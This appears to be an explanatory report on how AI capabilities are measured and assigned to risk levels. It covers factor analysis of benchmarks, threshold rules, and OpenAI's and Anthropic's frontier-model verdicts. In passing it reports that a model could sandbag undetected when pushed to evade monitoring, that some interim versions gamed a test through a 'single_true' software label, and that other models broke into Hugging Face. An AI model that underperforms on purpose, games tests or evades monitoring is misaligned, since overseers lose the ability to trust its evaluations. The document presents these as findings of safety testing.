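Much of the disagreement among the four views depends on how closely a model's abilities are related. If one underlying quantity explains nearly all of them, testers could predict a model's abilities from a single scale, and additional scales would add little. If no such quantity exists, a model's chemistry results are a poor guide to its hacking ability.

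Psychologists have asked the same question about human ability since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, to AI benchmarks.

### How factor analysis works

The analyst starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculates how strongly each pair of columns correlates. A correlation of 1 means the models' scores on two tests rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means the scores are unrelated. The analyst then looks for a single number per model that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how widely the models' scores differ.

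If every pair of tests has the same correlation, r, the share of the variance that one number can explain is

(1 + (number of tests − 1) × r) / number of tests.

The first principal component of ten standardized test scores explains 10% of their total variance if the tests are unrelated, the same as any single test contributes, and 73% if every pair has a correlation of 0.7.

The analyst can then look for a second number that explains part of what remains, then a third, and so on. Some will turn up by chance, so a common rule is to keep only those that explain more than the corresponding numbers usually do in random tables of the same size.

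The method has two versions, so percentages from different studies aren't exactly comparable. Principal component analysis is meant to explain all the variance, whereas factor analysis in the strict sense is meant to explain only the variance that the tests share.

Neither version identifies a cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical fact that scores rise together from the claim that a single capacity makes them do so. One number can summarise scores without causing them, just as a cost-of-living index summarises prices without causing them to rise.

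### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, but *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one large factor. Haznitrama and colleagues (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed newer models and also found one.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
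|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, which together explain 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor that explains 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor that explains 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | A first component that explains 79% |

A general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance in people's mental test scores. By this measure, AI models have a stronger general factor than people do.

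The three factors in the first study were roughly reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, a trade-off that a single score would not show. But 29 models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

One factor alone also fits Ilić and Gignac's data less well than the 66% suggests. The comparison with random tables favoured one factor, but a model with only one factor scored 0.814 on an index of fit, below their minimum of 0.95. They reached an acceptable fit by adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and by allowing scores on three pairs of similar tests to correlate more than the factors alone would predict.

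Zhu's study is especially useful because it fixed its hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis. It used a leaderboard from July 2026, on which 96 configurations (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Two of the four hypotheses failed:

- Zhu predicted that adjusting for release dates would lower the first factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 points. It fell by 14.9, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the near miss means little.
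- Zhu also predicted that, after the same adjustment, four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work would form a factor of their own. They didn't, so this study gives no sign that doing office work is a separate ability from answering exam questions.

### Epoch AI's single score

Epoch AI summarises each model's general capability in one number. Most models haven't taken the same tests, since old models are hopeless at new benchmarks and new models find old ones trivial. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimated the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks together. They had 1,324 scores, enough to fill about a fifth of the table. Their formula is

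expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This is the Rasch formula applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, with a separate slope for each benchmark. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, compared with 73% under the plain Rasch formula. Two models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark can be compared if other models were evaluated on both of their benchmarks.

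GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the original version of this scale, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. One old benchmark, WinoGrande, sets both the scale's zero and its unit, so these numbers have no meaning on their own.

The method can't show that capability has one dimension, because the formula assumes it does. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it mainly for simplicity. A fairer test is how well the single number reproduces the scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained 71% of the variation on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

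Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined this pattern with principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance, less than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and the analysis had to fill in missing scores. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It was high for models that were good at operating software but weak at video and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

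In the same analysis, Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics.

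A high correlation between benchmarks is consistent with either a contingent or a deep world, but the difference would matter for safety. In a contingent world, a developer could make a model much better at programming without making it better at designing pathogens, whereas in a deep world both abilities would improve together.

### Whether more dimensions predict better

Three studies from 2026 found that using more than one dimension slightly improves predictions, so one number doesn't capture everything that models have in common.

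Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method predicts a new model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to a few questions. When the method estimated several abilities for each model, its average error was less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 after 128, which was lower than when it estimated only one ability.

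This is weaker evidence against a main dimension than it sounds. The winning method includes a general ability that affects every question, and Krumdick and colleagues designed it to rely on that ability when it had little data. Sixteen questions could also hardly reveal so much about 112 tasks if models' abilities were unconnected. But the method used other models' results on those tasks, so the result doesn't show that anyone can predict performance on a task no model has tried. The main analysis also left out reasoning models.

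Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It distinguished right from wrong answers in unseen data with an AUROC of 0.95 (0.5 is chance), versus 0.90 for a general factor alone. A structure with no general factor also reached 0.95, but did much worse at explaining why scores on different benchmarks correlate. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the general factor is real and that a purely one-dimensional account is untenable.

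After re-ranking by the general factor, about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. So the factor separates strong models from weak ones much more reliably than it identifies the best.

In Zhu's study, a simple average of scores on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in scores on the paid-work benchmarks, and three factors predicted 81%. The three factors had no advantage under a different family of statistical methods, although those methods predicted less well overall.

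Someone choosing a chatbot could ignore a gain of 4 points, but a safety tester should be more careful because these figures are averages. A single number might predict eleven benchmarks almost perfectly and fail to predict the twelfth.

### Ranking models and matching them to people

A strong common factor means that models rank in much the same order on every test, but each model may still be at different human tiers on different skills. Suppose testers grade three systems on two skills, using tiers from 0 (no skill) to 5 (leading expert).

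| System | Answering chemistry questions | Planning experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

The correlation between the two skills is 0.98, so one number explains (1 + 0.98) / 2, or 99%, of the variance. Yet no system is at the same tier in both skills. System C answers questions at the level of a leading expert but plans experiments three tiers lower, so its average of 3.5 doesn't match its tier in either skill.

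The correlation misses this because it compares each system only with the other systems on the same test. If all three systems improved by three tiers at planning experiments, the correlation would still be 0.98, but B would be at tier 4 in both skills and C at tier 5 in both. A factor analysis can't tell these two situations apart. (Tiers are ordinal, so strictly we should compare only the rankings, which agree perfectly in both cases.)

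Suppose the data also include three people whose two skills are equal, at (2, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 5). The correlation is 1 among the people and 0.98 among the original systems, but only 0.60 among all six, because each group follows a different line. The share of the variation that one number explains falls from 99% to 80%. Most of the studies above include only models, so they can't reveal this difference.

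*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) included nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts, in the same analysis as the models. A single index didn't work, because most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers could fit one only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. With all the benchmarks, they used four dimensions and could compare people with the leading models of August 2026 on three of them.

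| Dimension | Position of the best models |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human tier |
| Long tasks done as an agent | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, but below experts |

The fourth dimension consists of older question-answering tests that nobody has run on the leading models.

These positions are rough. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The researchers also assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, so their analysis can't confirm that human tiers form a ladder. The science tests mostly reward wide recall, so the best model's score of 81% on one set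 of chemistry questions, compared with 43% for the experts, doesn't make it a better chemist. A single index failed because no one order of difficulty fits both groups, and that reason doesn't depend on these details.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that ten models' average scores on three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, so the models ranked in much the same order on both. But only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the same versions of the tests that people found harder. For the other eight, the agreement with people was near zero or negative. The study was small, with ten models and eleven people, but it shows that models can rank consistently across tests even when what is difficult for them differs from what is difficult for people.

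A strong factor still lets a tester estimate one skill from another. In the invented example, if a new system reached tier 4 on chemistry questions, the tester could reasonably guess that it was at about tier 1 for planning experiments. This would require a conversion table for each skill, based on tests of both people and models, and the tester would have to check the table whenever developers changed how they trained their models. Epoch AI already publishes curves that convert its index into an expected score on each benchmark, but nobody has comparable curves that convert it into human tiers across the skills that matter for safety policies.

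### What may make the factor look stronger

The size of the factor depends on which models and tests researchers choose. AI models improve at many things over time, so a sample that mixes old and new models will produce high correlations even between skills that have little to do with each other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age.

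Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. It warns that a wide range of model release dates raises these correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. These models would rank in the same order on almost any test.

In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. A substantial common factor remains in both studies after these adjustments. Zhu points out that the effect of date includes real progress,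 since developers have learned to build better models. But progress between 2019 and 2025 doesn't help a tester distinguish between two models released in the same month.

Krakauer tried to avoid the problem by analysing periods separately. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The fall is very weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised, because random scores for four models on four tests would often produce a first component that large.

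Overlapping tests also strengthen the factor. Three of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests covered general knowledge and correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which is almost like counting one test three times. If nine of ten tests measured exactly the same ability and the tenth measured something unrelated, one component would explain 90% of the variance. A developer who skipped the tenth test because of that figure would know nothing about the ability it measures.

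Similar training may produce a common factor too. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that language models look one-dimensional because they all start by learning to predict internet text. If so, the factor has a real cause, but that cause is specific to language models. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and couldn't do anything else, so it would have been far from the line that language models follow.

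Many public models are also lightly altered copies of a few originals, and Hardy and colleagues warn that counting them separately makes results look more precise than they are. These copies probably didn't create the factor that Ilić and Gignac found. They cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates and some other models, and got very similar results from two larger samples that kept more of the near-duplicates.

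The most serious omission is tasks that every model fails. If all models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test can't correlate with anything and the analyst has to leave it out. If every model failed the same 40 tasks out of 100, one factor might explain 80% of the variance on the other 60, but the analysis would omit the 40 tasks on which models fall furthest below people. The analyst also has to leave out tests that every model passes, for the same reason.

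Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that AI researchers haven't yet done the equivalent, and that this helps explain why one study finds three factors and another finds one. For example, Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave models picture puzzles, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average on standard benchmarks.

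The comparison with people may also be unfair in the other direction. People get tired and distracted, which adds noise to their scores and weakens the correlations between them. Benchmarks can also have thousands of questions, far more than a person would answer, which makes AI scores less noisy. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. This is still higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 usual among people, so test length doesn't fully explain the stronger factor in AI.

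### What data would settle the question

Researchers would need to give the same questions to models and to people from every tier that a safety policy might mention. The questions should include some that people find easy and models don't. Individual answers would be much more informative than totals, because they would show whether the same questions are hard for both groups. If people and models shared one main dimension, a single tier would summarize a model's capability well. If each group had its own main dimension, testers could use conversion tables. If models had no main dimension, testers would have to measure each skill separately.

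The models should come from different developers and have similar release dates. That will be difficult because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Researchers could repeat the study each year, but they would have to distinguish real changes in the structure of AI ability from changes in the tests.

They should also try to predict whole areas of work. Zhu held back one paid-work benchmark at a time, which left three similar ones to help predict it. Zhu says holding back all four would be a sharper test. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

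Even perfect predictions wouldn't show whether the factor is deep or contingent. To find out, a developer would have to train copies of one model on different skills and see what else improved. If a copy trained only on programming also became much better at planning experiments, the two abilities would probably have a common cause. If it didn't, they might be correlated across today's models only because developers chose to work on both.

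## How a system is assigned to a level

Even if researchers agreed on which abilities to measure, they would still need a rule for turning a model's scores into a level, and the choice of rule can change the level assigned as much as the scores can. Suppose a model attempts tasks in four tiers, from easy to hard, and the cut score for each tier is 70%.

| Tier | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
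| 1 | 95% | Pass |
| 2 | 60% | Fail |
| 3 | 75% | Pass |
| 4 | 40% | Fail |

Four reasonable rules give four different answers.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Highest tier passed | Tier 3 |
| Sustained performance | Tier 1, because the model fails tier 2 |
| Number of tiers passed | Tier 2, which is one of the tiers it failed |
| Average success rate | 67.5%, just below the cut score |

Another problem with the average is that it depends on what else is in the test. If the tester added an even easier tier and the model scored 95% on it, the average would rise to 73% and the same model would pass.

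Luck matters too when a score is close to the cutoff. In a tier of 20 tasks, a model needs 14 successes to pass. A model with a true success rate of 65% should fail, but it will succeed on 14 or more about 42% of the time.

### Licences and warnings

The best rule depends on which mistake you would rather make. A licence to work should require competence at every level, so the language testers' sustained-performance rule suits it. Nobody should license a pilot who lands well in a storm but sometimes forgets to lower the wheels, because most of the job is routine.

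The sustained-performance rule is poorly suited to warning of danger, because a model that can do a dangerous task is a threat even if it fails at easier ones. The rule puts the model above in tier 1, although it succeeds at three quarters of tier 3 tasks. If tier 3 included something dangerous, a developer who relied on the rule would badly understate the risk.

Taking the highest tier passed avoids this mistake but causes false alarms. A model may pass a tier by chance or because the tier's tasks happen to suit machines. If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a dangerous skill, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Averaging can place a model too high or too low, because it can hide both weaknesses and strengths.

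### Irregular's curve

Irregular published a procedure in 2025 that errs on the side of warning. Testers choose a success rate, such as 10%, before looking at the results. They run each evaluation several times and plot the model's success rate at each level of difficulty as a curve. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to the chosen rate.

A cut-off of 10% would be absurd for a surgeon, but it makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 22. (A real attacker might get fewer attempts, because a failure can alert the defenders.)

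Our four-tier model succeeds 40% of the time at the top tier, so with a 10% cut-off its level is above the top of the scale. With a 50% cut-off, and straight lines between the points, its level is about 3.7. With a 70% cut-off, the success curve crosses the cut-off three times, at about 1.7, 2.7 and 3.1, so the method gives no single level. Irregular expects success never to rise as difficulty increases, which it says is typical, so the procedure fails when a profile is jagged enough. Irregular also accepts that a single number loses information, but thinks decision-makers often need one.

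The assessment combines the level with a threat model, which sets out the combinations of skills that would make a particular harm possible. An AI model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. In Irregular's example, the threat is an AI that attacks large company networks by itself. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to that threat, but it becomes relevant if it also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

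Here is an invented case with two routes to the same attack.

| | Exploiting flaws | Moving between machines | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A requires | 3 | 2 | – |
| Route B requires | – | 3 | 4 |
| Model X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model Y | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Model X can follow Route A. Model Y can't follow either route, although its average level is 2.7 and Model X's is only 2. The procedure applies the strict rule within each route, where one missing skill stops the attack, and the lenient rule between routes, where one workable route is enough. This is probably the right structure for most dangers, but much of the difficulty then lies in writing the threat model, because an attack route that nobody thought of can't trigger a warning.

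### Fifteen models and a legal definition

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide "general-purpose" AI models, which it defines partly by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) proposes a way to test for this ability. Burden and colleagues wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

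The researchers used the ADeLe scales to measure four kinds of ability: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Two of these have two parts, so each model gets six scores. They then tried several ways of turning the scores into a yes or no.

One way to assign a level is to average a system's scores and compare the result with a threshold. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, and the harmonic mean divides n by the sum of 1/score. Low scores pull the last two down more. A model with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 3.25, a geometric mean of 2.83 and a harmonic mean of 2.29, so it would pass a threshold of 3 only with the arithmetic mean.

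The real models were much less sensitive to this choice. The table shows five of the fifteen.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

At every threshold from 1 to 5, in steps of 0.25, each of the fifteen models gets the same verdict whichever of the three means is used. The number of models that pass depends heavily on the threshold, falling from eight at 3.5 to four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues conclude that the threshold matters more than the formula, and suggest the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

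The similarity of the three means has been attributed to balanced abilities, which only partly explain it. The gaps between o1's three means imply that its scores typically lie almost a full level from their average. Even that much unevenness barely affects the means, so their agreement doesn't prove that a model has no weak spots.

The study also shows that a threshold can give awkward results for models close to it. Burden and colleagues say that 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table, so it would fail, while a much smaller DeepSeek model would pass. They warn that developers could game small differences near a threshold, and they leave the choice of threshold to the authorities.

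Another way is to count how many abilities reach the threshold. Requiring all six is close to the licence rule, and requiring any one is the warning rule. Changing the required number by one often changed the result for borderline models. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring something like three out of four domains, because even the best models have an occasional weakness and a stricter rule would exclude models that are general-purpose by most practical standards.

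The geometric and harmonic means are described as more cautious because they are slower to classify a model as general-purpose. In a test for dangerous capabilities, being slower to apply the label is riskier, since a dangerous model is more likely to be missed. A regulator who chose the harmonic mean for such a test out of caution would make the test less cautious.

### Grading Astra in biology

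OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how one developer handles these choices. The High threshold in biology and chemistry concerns help for novices. OpenAI thinks laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it gives the model four tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. It calls the tests' cut scores "indicative thresholds".

| Test | Cut score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
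|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it "precautionarily" as High. If OpenAI had required a pass on every test, Astra would have been below High.

The conclusion drawn from the tacit-knowledge test depends entirely on how OpenAI scores refusals. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, which lowers their scores without reducing their knowledge. It therefore counts a refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit on the model's knowledge. This is sensible for a warning, but better safety training makes the upper limit less informative, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

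Most of the cut scores are based on human performance. For three of the tests, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of a group of experts, the score that about a fifth of them beat. The groups were small, with 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the last. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best person's score, so one or two unusually good recruits could raise it. Beating most of these experts also doesn't show that a model can help a novice, and OpenAI says that laboratory trials might eventually change its conclusion.

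For the Critical threshold, which concerns new threats, OpenAI tests whether models can make predictions such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra passed none of the four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. The results support that conclusion because, if designing a new pathogen requires several skills, a model that clearly lacks one of them can't do it alone, however good it is at the rest. But this argument works only if the tests measure a necessary skill and the cut scores are in the right place. For three of the tests, OpenAI chose the cut scores after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult.

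It is also retiring two older tests for this threshold. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one would, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its label.

### What "cannot rule out" means

A test can show that a person or model has a skill, show fairly convincingly that the skill is missing, or be inconclusive. Whoever assigns the level has to decide how to treat inconclusive results. A licensing body treats them as failures, because candidates have to prove their competence. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, and acts on that, treats the model as having the capability.

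This follows from the costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. Stronger safeguards are worthwhile if

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p is above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, whenever p is above 1%. "Cannot rule out" is a rough version of this rule without numbers, so two companies could use the same phrase when one puts p at 5% and the other at 50%.

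Ruling out a capability takes a lot of testing. If a model fails ten attempts in a row, its true success rate could easily be 20%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, you would need 29 straight failures. For long hacking tasks, each attempt can take a day or more.

Failure is also weaker evidence than success, because a model that fails to break into a system might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or different tools. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability. A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The test was artificial, and OpenAI found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor, but the result makes a low score less reassuring.

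Requiring a developer to prove safety also gives it a reason to improve its tests, because poor tests cause delays and extra work. If it had to act only after danger was proven, poor tests would be convenient. The drawback is that when tests are poor enough, they can't rule anything out, and the level stops distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones.

### From "may be Critical" to release

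OpenAI applied this rule to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, and the whole process took less than a month.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical capability |
| 18 August | It reports that its largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run under new security rules |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra does meet the Critical threshold |
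| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The first announcement came the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion, which was based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that lacked the stronger security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

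Some of what followed had causes other than the threshold. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but other OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems. It is unclear how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the threshold alone.

The later verdict was a positive finding. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise it but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

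Other evidence was less clear. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another it remembered. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated and built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor.

In separate tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One of the two definitions of Critical requires success against many hardened systems, so it is debatable whether Astra meets that definition. A licensing examiner would probably have wanted more evidence. The Critical rating still seems right as a warning,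 because a single working attack on a popular browser could affect a huge number of people.

The same document therefore uses OpenAI's levels in two senses. Astra is High in biology because OpenAI could not confidently rule out that level of capability, and Critical in cybersecurity because OpenAI believes it has the capability. OpenAI judged Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which was below the cut score.

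OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical level. The company's leaders decide whether it has reduced the risks enough, after hearing from an internal advisory group. OpenAI reported that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for the previous model. The company initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. OpenAI itself therefore judged both the model's level and whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

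### Anthropic's verdicts and the cost of declaring a level

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

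Anthropic had more trouble assessing ability in AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its old threshold for entry-level research work, though it had growing doubts about such assessments. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because the most important precaution no longer depended on a verdict that nobody could reach with confidence.

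Companies wrote most of these thresholds before they had models anywhere near them. According to Axios, most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023. Models spend months close to a threshold, though companies may have expected them to be clearly above or below it. During that time, the threshold's wording, the choice of tests and the effort put into them all affect which level a model is assigned. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

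A developer's financial interests also make the judgement harder. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to make that declaration, and gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. A language examiner has no such conflict, because giving a diplomat a 3 doesn't cost the examiner money.

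Anthropic's solution was to attach fewer consequences to declaring a model's level. It dropped the implied promise to pause and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. This makes it easier for the company to be honest about a model's level, but it also means the level restrains the company less. Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to accept it, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still object that Anthropic judges its own progress and that its risk reports require review by outside experts only in narrow circumstances.
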